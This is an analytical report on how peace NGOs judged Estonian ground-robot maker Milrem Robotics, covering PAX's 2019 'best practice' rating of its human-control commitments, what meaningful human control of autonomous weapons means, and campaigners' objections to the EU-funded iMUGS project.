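# NGO assessments of Milrem Robotics and of its EU funding

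## Milrem Robotics and the groups that assessed it

Milrem Robotics is an Estonian company that makes unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs), which a person drives remotely or which steer themselves for part of the way. Some of them carry machine guns, grenade launchers or missiles. In 2019 PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, surveyed 50 arms makers about autonomous weapons and counted Milrem among four that showed "best practice". Groups that campaign against the arms trade have opposed the European Union programmes that finance iMUGS and iMUGS2, two robotics projects led by Milrem. These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because the groups were mostly addressing different questions.

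### The company and its vehicles

Kuldar Väärsi founded Milrem in 2013 and still heads it from Tallinn, though EDGE Group of the United Arab Emirates now owns the majority. Its engineers started work on a ground robot in late 2014 and showed it at a London arms fair the next year. They named it THeMIS, for Tracked Hybrid Modular Infantry System. It is a low tracked vehicle, 2.4 metres long and weighing about 1.6 tonnes, with an electric drive and a diesel generator. It can carry 1.2 tonnes and reaches 20 kilometres per hour. Because the design is modular, the buyer decides what the vehicle carries, which may be ammunition boxes, a stretcher, cameras, bomb-disposal gear or a gun.

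Most early uses of THeMIS were unarmed. Estonian soldiers took it to Mali in 2019 on a French-led counter-terrorism operation, and Ukrainian forces have used it since 2022 to move supplies, evacuate the wounded and clear mines. Milrem did not announce the first armed THeMIS for Ukraine until January 2025, as Santos (2025) reported for the defence publisher Janes. The Netherlands has pledged more than 100 of the vehicles to Ukraine, and an assembly line in the Dutch town of Born has built the first of them, according to Sprenger (2026) in *Dutch plant for combat-zone robots offers fresh supply pipeline for Ukraine*.

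The company's other vehicle, the Type-X, is designed for fighting, unlike the cargo THeMIS, which has obvious harmless uses. Milrem unveiled it in 2020 as a 12-tonne, six-metre combat vehicle that could carry an autocannon of up to 50 millimetres and travel with armoured units.

Milrem does not supply the gun in either case. Other firms build the weapons and fit them to its vehicles, usually on a remote weapon station, a motorised mount with cameras that a person aims and fires from a screen. *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019), the PAX study that contains the survey, lists many of these pairings. Singapore Technologies put its station on a THeMIS in 2016. The missile maker MBDA added a system with two anti-tank missiles and a machine gun. In September 2019 a team from Raytheon and Lockheed Martin fired Javelin missiles from a modified THeMIS, using a station from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg.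 Kongsberg later ran a live-fire demonstration of a heavier station on a Type-X in Slovenia (Stronell, *Kongsberg tests RT40 Protector weapon station on Type-X*). Milrem's press release *Milrem Showcases Advanced THeMIS Combat UGV* (Joint Forces News, 2025) advertises the vehicle's ability to take combat systems from leading suppliers.

This division of labour makes Milrem harder to judge than a missile maker, which designs the system that finds and hits the target and can be asked directly how it does so. Milrem designs the vehicle that carries the weapon. It can speak with authority about its own driving software, but how an armed THeMIS treats a possible target depends largely on another firm's product, on how the two firms connect it to the vehicle and on what the buyer changes afterwards. Milrem's statements about the vehicle can therefore be true without fully describing the weapon.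 The company is still involved in the armed versions, since it chooses its partners and markets those versions alongside them.

### What "autonomous" can mean on one vehicle

At a Paris arms fair in June 2022, Milrem and the Belgian gunmaker FN Herstal demonstrated a THeMIS carrying FN Herstal's deFNder Medium weapon station. It is a useful example because the two firms said which of them supplied what. It involves three functions that people call autonomous, and they raise very different concerns.

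According to Joint Forces News' *Milrem and FN Herstal THeMIS Combat with deFNder* (2022), which reproduces the firms' press release, Milrem's driving software lets the THeMIS vehicle follow a soldier, return to its starting point, travel between points chosen by a person and avoid obstacles. PAX does not object to this in principle. Slijper gives navigation as an example of military AI that is not necessarily a problem.

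The software that detects and tracks objects is FN Herstal's. The station can automatically track possible targets and classify them. An FN Herstal executive said in the release that this helps overcome the delay in the radio link. The operator sees a slightly delayed picture, so a moving object may have left the spot by the time a command reaches the gun. Software on the vehicle can keep the sights on the object in the meantime.

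As for selecting and attacking targets, the firms said that only a human operator controls the weapon on this vehicle. *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, describes the systems that worry campaigners as those in which sensor processing, rather than a human, determines the object of attack. Turning the 2022 vehicle into such a system would require letting the station's classification of an object lead directly to firing, but no change to the gun.

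Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024), a submission to the UN Secretary-General by a British disarmament group, makes the same point about an armed drone. The drone is part of an autonomous weapons system if a separate computer and sensor system directs its fire, but not if an operator directs it at a specific target. Looking at a THeMIS in an exhibition hall therefore cannot settle the question. The 2022 release's description of "autonomous functions" as limited to mobility does not help much either. It fairly describes Milrem's own software, but FN Herstal says in the same release that the armed vehicle as a whole also tracked and classified targets automatically.

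### Lethal autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

According to Slijper, PAX defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a weapon system that can select and attack individual targets without meaningful human control.

Article 36 coined the phrase as "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Article 36 (2016) derives it from two premises: that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, without really understanding the situation, is not exercising control in any substantive sense. The second premise matters in the THeMIS example. The statement that a human fires rules out the plainest kind of lethal autonomous weapon, but it does not show that the human had the time and information to disagree with the classification on the screen. The 2022 release contains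 no information on either.

What would show it? The 2016 paper proposes four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent to the people who use it;
- accurate information for the user about the aim of the attack, the technology and the place of use;
- human judgement and action at the right time, with a chance to intervene;
- accountability, for the commander and also for those who make and maintain the system.

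The group also reasons that, in equally complex surroundings, a machine that works independently over a larger area or for longer is harder to predict, and so less under control. If a hypothetical THeMIS had permission to fire on armoured vehicles at a single road junction for five minutes, its commander could form a reasonable idea of what might pass. The commander could not do so if the permission covered a whole valley overnight, although the software would be identical.

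Article 36 also argues from the law of war, which places duties on the people who plan or decide upon an attack, such as verifying that the target is a military one. It concludes that a machine must not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. Otherwise "an attack" could stretch to cover a whole operation, and one approval at the start would replace all the judgements the law requires during it.

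How much human control is enough remains unsettled, and critics have called the word "meaningful" vague. Article 36 largely accepts this, but replies that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague, and that the phrase "meaningful human control" was always a way to structure a negotiation and not its result. This seems right, but it makes companies harder to grade, because two people can accept PAX's definition word for word and still disagree about whether a particular vehicle falls under it.

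The groups also use "autonomous weapon" slightly differently, which adds to the confusion. PAX defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that lacks meaningful human control, so any weapon that fits the definition is objectionable. Article 36 uses "autonomous weapons systems" more broadly, to include existing anti-missile guns that fire when sensor data match a general target profile. It would regulate those guns rather than ban them, since their users can understand what triggers them and can limit where and for how long they run.

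### What the groups want

PAX and Article 36 both want binding international rules on autonomous weapons. PAX works to protect civilians in war and co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty. It wants states to ban lethal autonomous weapons and, until they do, wants arms makers to pledge publicly not to contribute to such weapons. Article 36, a small team of policy specialists, is also a founding member of the campaign. It proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and obligations to keep all others under meaningful human control. Article 36 lists PAX among the partners that have supported it, but stresses that neither is bound by the other's positions. Neither group's case on autonomous weapons depends on ending arms production, and one of Article 36's directors sits on the British defence ministry's advisory panel on AI ethics.

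The European Network Against Arms Trade (ENAAT), an informal network of 21 peace groups in 14 countries, dates from a 1984 conference in the Netherlands. According to ENAAT's *About us*, its members regard the arms trade itself as a threat to peace and the arms industry as a driver of exports and military spending. Since 2016 ENAAT has campaigned against what it calls EU militarisation, particularly the use of taxpayers' money to subsidise arms makers. It argues that the subsidies help European firms to export, feed a global arms race and draw money and attention away from preventing conflict.

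Centre Delàs, a Spanish peace research centre, is a member of ENAAT. The centre grew out of a campaign against the arms trade that began in 1988, and IANSA's *Our members*, a directory of groups that work on small arms, lists its subjects as disarmament, military spending and the manufacture and trade of arms. The Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy institute founded in 1974, is not a member, but it published *Fanning the flames* by Akkerman, Brunet and colleagues (2022), a critique of the EU's defence programmes, with ENAAT and the Dutch group Stop Wapenhandel. PAX and Article 36 do not appear in ENAAT's *Our Members* either, so it would be a mistake to attribute PAX's opinion of Milrem to the network, or the network's to PAX.

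PAX and ENAAT have different aims, so they could judge the same company differently. If Milrem could prove that a person makes every decision to fire from a THeMIS, that would answer PAX's main worry about lethal autonomous weapons. It would barely affect ENAAT's objection, because ENAAT would oppose an EU grant even for a remotely driven gun carriage with no autonomy. A company that built a lethal autonomous weapon entirely with its own money would fail PAX's standard but fall outside ENAAT's campaign on EU subsidies, even if ENAAT's members disliked the product.

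### How the EU came to fund military research

For most of its history the EU did not spend its research money on weapons. Horizon 2020, its €80 billion research programme for 2014–2020, could support only civilian work or work with both civilian and military uses, as the European Defence Agency's *Preparatory Action on Defence Research (PADR)* (2017) explains. The agency argued for a change on the grounds that national spending on defence research had fallen by 32% in real terms between 2006 and 2014. The EU first funded a €1.4 million pilot project from its 2015 and 2016 budgets. The preparatory action followed in 2017, with a proposed €90 million over three years for research. Next came the European Defence Industrial Development Programme (EDIDP), for which the European Commission (2019) set aside up to €500 million in 2019–2020 to develop equipment jointly. The EDIDP paid for most of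 iMUGS. Its successor, the European Defence Fund (EDF), opened in 2021 and is the main funder of iMUGS2. The fund is more than ten times as large as the EDIDP. The European Commission's *The European Defence Fund in detail* gives its budget as nearly €7.3 billion for 2021–2027, while the Commission's *European Defence Fund* gives €7.95 billion in current prices. By December 2025 the fund had supported 224 projects with around €4 billion, according to EU Reporter's *Commission allocates €1 billion to boost collaborative European defence research and development* (2025). The Commission says this cooperation makes European defence stronger and its industry more competitive. ENAAT says the EU first used the common budget for military research in 2017 and crossed a red line by doing so.

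### Where international rules stand

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. On 21 November 2026, at the end of a week of talks in Geneva, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not agree that it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that disappointed campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for the weak wording. Seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, had proposed opening negotiations on firmer rules, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. Russia and the United States are among the leading developers of AI weapons and, according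 to ABC News, want fewer restrictions on building them.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement. It gives government experts a text to draft and a date, but whatever they produce will still need consensus, which is why Article 36 had argued in 2024 for negotiations in a forum that no single country could block. No treaty yet specifies how much control a person must keep over a gun on a THeMIS. PAX had even less guidance in 2019 and wrote its own criteria.

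## The 2019 PAX survey and Milrem's best-practice rating

PAX published *Slippery Slope* in November 2019 as one of four reports on who might build lethal autonomous weapons. The others covered states, technology companies and universities. Slijper wanted arms makers to state publicly how much human control they require over weapons, so PAX asked the companies for their positions. The grades mostly reflect how clearly they answered.

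### How PAX graded 50 arms makers

Slijper started with the companies ranked among the 20 largest arms producers on two lists, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the trade paper Defense News. PAX then added companies further down the lists that were active in unmanned systems, and about a dozen smaller makers of niche products. Milrem, then six years old, was almost certainly one of these smaller makers.

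PAX sent each company its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. It asked whether the company was researching, developing or producing such weapons or key components of them, and whether it had a position or policy to ensure that its work did not contribute to them. PAX asked companies to share their policy or explain why they had none.

Only 11 of the 50 companies replied, and eight of them answered the questions. Two Israeli companies, Elbit and Israel Aerospace Industries, replied without answering. Northrop Grumman was the only American company to reply, and PAX's emails to four of the largest Chinese producers bounced. European companies replied much more often than American ones. A company had to reply to earn the top grade, and all four that earned it are European.

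Slijper combined the replies with material from company websites and the military press, and ranked the companies on three criteria:

- whether the company develops technology that is relevant to lethal autonomous weapons;
- whether it works on increasingly autonomous weapons;
- whether it has committed to not contributing to lethal autonomous weapons.

PAX rated four companies "best practice", 16 "medium concern" and 30 "high concern". The best-practice companies were Milrem, Leonardo of Italy, QinetiQ of Britain and Arquus, a French subsidiary of Volvo that makes armoured vehicles. "High concern" meant that a company worked on relevant weapons technology and had given PAX no meaningful answer. Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon all received that rating.

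### What Milrem told PAX

Slijper wrote that Milrem's THeMIS had attracted more attention than any other ground robot, seemed to have become the industry standard for tracked UGVs, and gave the big weapon makers an established platform for developing armed ones. The vehicle was still quite limited in 2019. Two soldiers had to operate it from within 100 metres and keep it in sight, and it could run on electricity alone for about an hour and a half. Slijper judged it "far from being a lethal autonomous weapon", but noted that Milrem was keen to make it navigate more independently.

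Milrem answered in two emails, on 25 and 27 September 2019. In the first it said that humans should always keep control over all defence systems, including weapons, and that its own research and development followed this rule. PAX then asked how the rule applied to Milrem's vehicles. A spokesperson replied that Milrem developed autonomy only for mobility. The spokesperson said the vehicle could drive itself between waypoints and avoid obstacles, so "it's simply not possible to autonomously target". Milrem also said that it always chose partners who shared its values and positions to put weapons on THeMIS, and that this ensured the final product would respect them.

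PAX applied three criteria. Milrem clearly develops relevant technology, since a vehicle that drives itself and can carry a missile launcher is an obvious starting point for an autonomous weapon. Whether it works on increasingly autonomous weapons depends on what one counts, because its driving software was becoming more autonomous but the weapons belonged to other firms. It does well on the third criterion, a commitment, because it had stated one without qualification.

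The answer about mobility covers only Milrem's own software. It leaves out who aims the gun, what that person sees and how long they have to decide. FN Herstal's weapon station did track and classify targets in the 2022 demonstration. A vehicle maker also gives up less than a missile maker by promising not to automate targeting, because it has no targeting software. This applies to both Arquus and Milrem.

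### Why Milrem ranked above "medium concern"

Milrem's "best practice" rating is puzzling given the key to PAX's table. The key defines "medium concern" as covering companies that work on relevant autonomous weapons technology and explain in their reply how they ensure human control, and Milrem seems to fit that description. The entry for "best practice" requires only the explanation and does not mention technology. The natural way to reconcile the two entries is to reserve "best practice" for companies that give the explanation and do not work on relevant technology.

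Slijper cannot have applied the key that way, because Milrem was not the only company in the top group with relevant products. PAX's table lists the nEUROn combat drone and the dual-mode Brimstone missile under Leonardo, and the Taranis combat drone under QinetiQ. Slijper concedes that some of the four companies may still make weapons with a degree of autonomy.

PAX explained the grade more simply in *The Slippery Slope to Autonomous Killing Machines* (2019), an opinion piece for the news agency IPS, saying that the four companies "have in place a policy or statement to not develop lethal autonomous weapons". PAX's press release also describes the survey as rating companies by their commitment. A clear enough commitment therefore probably outweighed the products, although Slijper never explains the individual grades.

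The companies that narrowly missed the top grade fit this reading. BAE Systems, Northrop Grumman, Singapore Technologies and Thales all told PAX that they were not making lethal autonomous weapons, but Slijper found their positions less clear:

- Northrop Grumman had no policy that specifically covered the subject.
- Singapore Technologies said that it obeyed the law and its treaty obligations.
- BAE wanted human "input" over the use of force, and Slijper objected that "input" suggests a more distant role than "control".
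- Thales's chief executive had told journalists that it was not hard to say no to killer robots, but the company's reply to PAX described general principles for AI.

PAX was not equally strict with every company, though. It required best-practice companies to have a clear position on keeping a human in the loop. Leonardo's reply also endorsed having a human *on* the loop, which usually means a person supervises the system and can stop it but does not have to approve each action. Milrem wrote of "human control" without saying that the control must be meaningful, and Slijper did not object.

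Under PAX's key, a company could be graded "medium concern" without answering the questions, but not "best practice". Eight companies answered and four of those got "best practice", so at most four could have reached "medium concern" by explaining themselves. If PAX followed its key, the other 12 or more companies with that grade did not reply, and PAX knew of no relevant weapons work by them.

### What the grade does not cover

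PAX acknowledged most of the survey's limits. Companies do not publish all the technical details of their products, so Slijper drew no conclusions about how autonomous any particular system was or how much control its operators had. The grades also do not account for where a company exports its products or whether it makes other controversial weapons, so Milrem's "best practice" rating does not reflect who buys THeMIS. PAX did not inspect the vehicle or check the company's account of its software.

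Slijper also gave a reason to be careful with such accounts. Arms makers had used "autonomous" as a selling point for years, but once autonomous weapons became controversial, many changed their product descriptions to mention human control or a human in the loop. A new description therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the weapon has changed.

Grading commitments still makes sense for a group trying to get companies to state their positions publicly. Slijper argued that each company that speaks out strengthens the norm of human control, and critics can quote a public promise if the company later breaks it. However, the "best practice" rating does not certify the armed versions of THeMIS, which PAX never assessed for that purpose.

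### Do Milrem's partners share its position?

Milrem's claim about its partners is the easiest of its replies to check, because PAX surveyed several of those partners. The table lists each partner's contribution to an armed THeMIS up to 2019, alongside what Slijper recorded about that partner.

| Partner | Contribution | PAX's record of the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore Technologies | ADDER weapon station, 2016 | Said it made no lethal autonomous weapons; apparently no specific position |
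| FN Herstal | deFNder weapon station | Not surveyed |
| Nexter, now part of KNDS | ARX-20 weapon station, shown in 2018 | No statement from KNDS |
| MBDA | IMPACT system, with two anti-tank missiles and a machine gun; a 2019 plan for six Brimstone missiles | Not surveyed under its own name |
| Kongsberg | Protector weapon station | No statement |
| Raytheon and Lockheed Martin | Javelin missiles, test-fired in September 2019 | Both "high concern" |
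| QinetiQ | Titan, the modified THeMIS used in the Javelin test | "Best practice" |

The Javelin test took place in the same month as Milrem's emails, though nothing in Slijper's account suggests that the Javelins chose their own targets. PAX could find no clear policy at Raytheon or Lockheed Martin, but its "high concern" rating does not prove that they reject human control. Lockheed Martin's slogan was that the future of autonomy "isn't human-less", and Slijper could not work out what that meant. Milrem may have had private assurances from both firms, but it did not mention any in the replies that Slijper quotes. Of Milrem's partners, QinetiQ best supports its claim, since QinetiQ had an explicit policy and PAX gave it the same grade as Milrem.

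MBDA's plan to put Brimstone missiles on THeMIS raises a harder problem. Slijper cites SIPRI's description of the dual-mode Brimstone as the only guided munition then in service that could select its own targets. The operator assigns the missile an area, and it searches there for anything matching a predefined type of target. PAX also used the missile as one of two opening examples in the opinion piece for IPS. Slijper mentions MBDA's plan but doesn't connect it to SIPRI's description.

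The plan was MBDA's, and Slijper does not say which version of the missile it involved. If a THeMIS did carry dual-mode Brimstones, Milrem could still truthfully say that its own autonomy was only for mobility, even though the vehicle carried a missile that looked for its own targets. Whether a human had meaningful control would then depend on how large an area the operator had assigned and what else was in it. Milrem does not address such a case in its replies, though the claim about partners would need to cover it.

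Milrem has also been more directly involved in arming its vehicles than the reply about mobility suggests. In September 2020, Estonia and the Netherlands agreed to buy seven THeMIS vehicles together, three for Estonia and four for a Dutch brigade. According to the Estonian Defence Forces' 2020 annual report, Milrem was the systems integrator, responsible for installing other firms' equipment, including weapons. The report says the weapons on the Dutch vehicles are "of course" under human control, but it does not explain how.

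### QinetiQ's policy and Milrem's

PAX gave QinetiQ and Milrem the same grade on rather different evidence. QinetiQ had a group-wide policy on unmanned systems, written by its ethics committee and approved by its main board. The company also applied the policy to an armed robot, the Titan Strike, on which only trained military personnel could decide what to target and when to fire. In Slijper's account, Milrem's position rests on two emails from a spokesperson.

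Milrem's *Policy of Ethical Development of Systems with Intelligent Functions* is undated, but it probably came after the survey, because PAX asked for any such policy in 2019 and quoted only Milrem's emails. QinetiQ prohibits developing "any system capable of firing a weapon without human intervention", and Milrem's central rule uses nearly the same words but ends with "Meaningful Human Control".

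As written, this makes Milrem's rule stricter, since pressing a fire button is an intervention but not necessarily meaningful control. The rule is also harder to enforce, because it is harder to establish that someone had meaningful control than that they pressed a button.

The policy also goes further than the emails. It applies to "all platforms and payloads", so it covers the gun as well as the vehicle. Milrem told PAX that it chose partners who shared its values, but the policy requires partners, clients and staff to commit to human control.

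PAX had recommended that companies make a public commitment and adopt a clear policy, and Milrem's document does both. It is weaker on the measures PAX suggested for putting a policy into practice. PAX wanted an ethics committee to assess each new project, and contracts with defence ministries and other arms makers to prohibit the technology's use in lethal autonomous weapons. Milrem's policy mentions neither measure, and it sets out no consequences for a client that ignores the commitment. On PAX's last recommendation, that employees should be able to discuss their concerns openly, Milrem writes only that it welcomes initiatives from inside and outside the company.

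Of these gaps, the contract clause seems the most important for Milrem, because buyers can refit its modular vehicles after delivery.

### Milrem's later statements and the afterlife of the rating

Milrem's public line has stayed much the same. In an interview for the magazine MilTech, Väärsi said that weapons would always remain fully under human control and that AI merely helped the vehicle to move (Barone, 2022, *The Continuing Evolutions of UGVs*). He thought that people now saw combat UGVs as tools that keep troops safe rather than as killer robots. He also expected the vehicles to become significantly more autonomous and to carry weapons much more often, which is compatible with his promise of human control but makes it more important. At a London arms fair in September 2025, another Milrem executive stressed that UGVs enhance soldiers and do not replace them (Saxena, 2025, *UGVs Are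 Here to Enhance Soldiers, Not Replace Them*). That could be true whether or not a human decides on each shot.

Milrem's ethics policy does not mention PAX's grade, but an Estonian think tank cited it in a somewhat altered form. *Reining in Autonomous Weapons* (Idarand, 2023) said the policy had helped Milrem to a "highly responsible" rank in the PAX survey. PAX had no such rank. Its "best practice" grade described how a company had answered a question about one kind of weapon, whereas "highly responsible" sounds like a judgment of the whole company. It is also doubtful that the policy contributed to the grade, since Slijper's account of Milrem relies on the emails.

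Idarand suggests why a company would want such a policy. He argues that firms working on military autonomy must show the public that they understand the ethical and legal problems, both to build trust and to avoid a public rebuke. He worries that hostile opinion could cut off research money and discourage firms from defence work. If he is right, Milrem has a commercial interest in promising human control. The promise may still be sincere, but that interest is a reason to want further evidence.

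PAX's later work has focused on states and a treaty. *Increasing Complexity* (2023) covers possible elements of a treaty and then AI, automatic target recognition and swarms. In *machines should not decide on life and death*, a statement on UN talks in Geneva, PAX urges governments to start negotiating. Neither is a new ranking of arms makers, so neither replaces the 2019 rating.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) gives THeMIS as an example of a lethal autonomous weapon that uses AI, and mentions its autonomous navigation. Six years earlier, Slijper had judged THeMIS to be far from such a weapon. Milrem developed the vehicle further in between, but part of the disagreement is probably about definitions, since PAX does not count a vehicle as a lethal autonomous weapon just because it drives itself.

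## The first EU grant, iMUGS, and the objections to it

PAX had asked Milrem about human control, but groups that campaign against the arms trade cared more about who pays for weapons. In June 2020, the European Commission awarded €30.6 million to a consortium led by Milrem for the integrated Modular Unmanned Ground System (iMUGS). Akkerman and colleagues rank the grant as the fifth largest in the two programmes that preceded the European Defence Fund.

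Their 2022 report is the fullest critique of those programmes and names both Milrem and iMUGS. However, it does not accuse Milrem of misconduct, and most of its objections are to the programmes as a whole.

### The project and its partners

The aim was a European standard for ground robots. Army Technology describes a modular architecture that would fit into a standardised set of air and ground vehicles, communications equipment, sensors, payloads and algorithms. In principle, an army could then combine one maker's vehicle with another's radio or camera. The states behind the project also wanted robots that could work alongside crewed vehicles and in coordinated groups, called swarms.

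The consortium planned to base its prototype on Milrem's existing THeMIS vehicle, with a specific list of payloads, Army Recognition reported. Milrem and the Commission signed the grant agreement in the week of 7 December 2020, according to Fiorenza's *Milrem-led consortium receives EU grant to develop European standard unmanned ground system*. Thirteen organisations from seven countries took part. Besides Milrem, they included Safran and Nexter from France, Krauss-Maffei Wegmann and Diehl from Germany, and smaller companies such as Bittium of Finland. The reported total cost was €32.6 million, so the EU paid about 94% of it. The European Commission (2022) puts the share at around 93%.

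In October 2022, Safran and Nexter led a demonstration at Versailles in which ground robots carried out reconnaissance, evacuation and resupply missions. Another followed in Germany that December. Defense Advancement's *European Defense Consortium Delivers Unmanned Ground System Project* (2023) announced the project's completion in June 2023.

iMUGS also belonged to Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), a framework through which EU members run joint military projects. According to PESCO's *Integrated Unmanned Ground System* (2025), the final technical and performance reports closed in May 2023 and the financial report in November 2024. One criterion for success was a tested platform whose architecture "can become a standard" for later work. That is an easier test than whether armies have adopted it.

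### The terms of the money

The grant came from the EDIDP, which funded the stage between research and production. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1092* (2018), a consortium needed at least three eligible organisations from three member states. If a project included prototypes or testing, as iMUGS did, at least two member states also had to intend to buy the product or use the technology. Akkerman and colleagues object that this condition means the EU encourages governments to buy weapons as well as helping companies to develop them.

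The 94% is surprisingly high for a project with a prototype. The EU could pay the full cost of studies, design and testing, but only 20% of the cost of prototyping. Bonuses, including ten percentage points for PESCO projects and others for involving small and medium-sized companies, could raise that share by at most 35 points, to 55%. If the reported €32.6 million was also the eligible cost, prototyping made up at most about 14% of it, which fits a project that started from a finished vehicle.

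### What the campaigners objected to

ENAAT's first statements came well before the award and were not about Milrem. In June 2018, ENAAT's *The European Defence Fund will merely benefit the industry* warned that the fund would subsidise research on "controversial weaponry", which states would then use or export to suit their industrial or strategic interests. It also predicted an arms race in autonomous weapons. That November, ENAAT's *44 non-profit organisations across Europe alert on 4 major risks* called for a public debate on the fund, which then had a draft budget of €13 billion.

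By 2022, Akkerman and colleagues had counted 62 projects under the EDIDP and the earlier preparatory action on defence research, with a combined €576.5 million in EU funding. They analysed the technology in 34 of these and found unmanned systems in at least 12 and AI in at least six. They called iMUGS and two other projects "controversial" because they combined the two technologies, but conceded that the available information was too vague for final conclusions about the risks of any one project.

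Their evidence on iMUGS was thin. To see how openly the projects shared information, they searched Google in August 2021 for each project's name together with "EDA project" and found nothing for iMUGS. But the European Defence Agency (EDA) did not manage the EDIDP, and Milrem had put out press releases about iMUGS in June and December 2020. Their classification of iMUGS is also inconsistent. One table marks it as a "disruptive combat system", but the later summary lists only three other projects in that category and puts iMUGS among tools that could serve either defence or combat.

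Some of the campaigners' objections would apply to any military grant. ENAAT argues that the EU is abandoning its origins as a peace project and that the money should go to health care, education and other social needs. The details of iMUGS are relevant to the campaigners' other complaints, which are about large companies, exports, autonomous weapons and weak checks.

### Did the large arms companies benefit?

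According to Akkerman and colleagues, 68.4% of the money went to France, Germany, Italy and Spain, which have the EU's largest arms companies. That percentage covers only the 29 projects for which the EU had published a breakdown by participant. Those projects were worth €280.9 million, a little under half of the total. Akkerman and colleagues also argue that the industry helped to design the programmes for its own benefit. Nine of the 16 members of the Commission's advisory group on defence research came from arms companies, arms research institutes or the industry's lobby organisation. The participating companies and institutes later received more than €86 million.

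iMUGS looks like a counterexample at first. Milrem was a young company from a small country, and neither it nor the partners named above had a seat in the advisory group, although the lobby organisation did. Estonia came seventh among the recipient countries, with €10.3 million, ahead of Belgium, the Netherlands and Poland. The Commission described the EDIDP as a programme for all member states and for companies of every size, and its rules rewarded consortia that gave work to smaller firms.

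Most of the iMUGS grant went to Milrem's partners. Milrem received €5.9 million from the two programmes combined, so its share of the iMUGS grant was less than a fifth. Safran received €22.3 million across all its projects with published figures, Krauss-Maffei Wegmann and Nexter €6.9 million together, and Diehl €5.3 million, but Akkerman and colleagues do not say how much of this came from iMUGS. In a press release that appears in Joint Forces' *iMUGS ~ 30.6m Euros Award For Milrem Robotics Consortium* (2020), Milrem itself described the consortium as including "several major defence, communication and cybersecurity companies".

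Besides money, the large companies may have gained technical knowledge. In their chapter on France, Akkerman and colleagues predict that French companies will use EU projects to catch up in drones and robots by working with more advanced firms elsewhere. They don't mention iMUGS there, but it paired Safran and Nexter with a specialist in ground robots. iMUGS is good evidence that a small company could lead a major project, but much weaker evidence that small companies received most of the benefit.

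### Exports

The complaint about exports fits iMUGS better. One of the EDIDP's official objectives was to make European arms makers more competitive in the "global marketplace", and applications scored better if they promised new market opportunities. Yet the EU left export policy entirely to the member states, so the Commission could pay for nearly all of a project without any general say over which countries later bought the result.

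Akkerman and colleagues quote Taavi Veskimägi, who chaired the council of the Estonian Defence Industry Association, as saying that taking part in EDIDP projects gave Estonian companies opportunities to export more. They accept that it was too early in 2022 to say which exports the two programmes would produce. iMUGS was the only project in the programmes with an Estonian coordinator. Its effect on exports would be hard to isolate even now, because Milrem was already selling THeMIS abroad before the project began.

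Milrem is also now majority-owned by EDGE Group, a company from the United Arab Emirates, a country that Akkerman and colleagues list among the controversial destinations for European arms. Under the EDIDP's rules on foreign control, a company with a non-EU owner could take part only if its home government approved guarantees, including that the results would not leave the EU without that government's approval. A company had to repay the grant if it transferred ownership of the results outside the EU in a way that went against the programme's objectives.

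These rules protect Europe's security and industry, but they were not designed to keep weapons away from governments that abuse human rights, which is ENAAT's concern. If Estonia approved a sale, the EDIDP's rules gave the Commission no power to refuse it on human rights grounds.

### A drift towards autonomous weapons?

Akkerman and colleagues write that EU programmes did not yet permit research on fully autonomous lethal weapons. They fear that funding for other autonomous systems could still lead to such weapons, "perhaps unwittingly".

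They were too generous to the EDIDP on this point. Its regulation excluded only products that international law prohibits. The preamble mentions systems built specifically to kill with no human control over the decision to attack, but only makes their eligibility subject to developments in international law. No treaty banned such systems, so the EDIDP did not clearly exclude them. The EDF's later regulation names lethal autonomous weapons and excludes some of them, as Article 36 (2024) points out.

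Nothing in the public descriptions of iMUGS suggests that it used this gap. Akkerman and colleagues list its main technologies as unmanned systems, teamwork between crewed and uncrewed vehicles, secure communications and "autonomous control", which they define as control of navigation. They also say that the AI in the projects they examined was unrelated to attack functions. This agrees with what Milrem had told PAX about mobility. In December 2020, Milrem added that the system it was developing would be under meaningful human control.

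The worry about drift is still reasonable, because a modular standard makes it easier to add new payloads, including weapons. The preamble to the EDIDP regulation describes strikes on military targets as one of the operational uses of unmanned vehicles and states that the rules should not hinder legitimate use.

Swarming raises a more specific problem. One of the Belgian partners worked on a control station that could let one operator run a large fleet of drones and ground robots. The problem arises if the robots are armed, because the operator would have less time to think about each target. Akkerman and colleagues argue that controlling a swarm weakens the operator's sense of responsibility, and may also unfairly leave that person accountable for the outcome.

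Milrem's promise of human control would not fully satisfy these critics even for a single vehicle. They point to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when an American Patriot missile system identified a British jet as a target and its two crew members died. Days later a Patriot shot down an American plane. People were in the loop both times, but the critics think they relied too heavily on the machine. Akkerman and colleagues also consider remotely controlled combat drones controversial in themselves, partly because distance may make killing easier. PAX's survey covered a much narrower class of weapon.

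### The checks on law and ethics

Akkerman and colleagues call the EU's legal and ethical checks a "box-ticking exercise" that relies mainly on applicants' self-assessments. In making this criticism, they treat two programmes with different procedures as one.

Applicants to the preparatory action had to complete a self-assessment on ethical, legal and societal questions, and outside reviewers then wrote a report. Akkerman and colleagues looked at ten of these reports, all partly redacted. The reviewers had cleared six projects outright and four conditionally, and they wanted a further ethics check during the work for nine of the ten. That is more scrutiny than "box-ticking" implies, though the forms had no specific questions about AI.

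iMUGS got less scrutiny than this. The EDIDP did not require an ethics self-assessment at all. Applicants declared that their project complied with international law, and the Commission and outside experts then checked the declaration against the details of the proposal.

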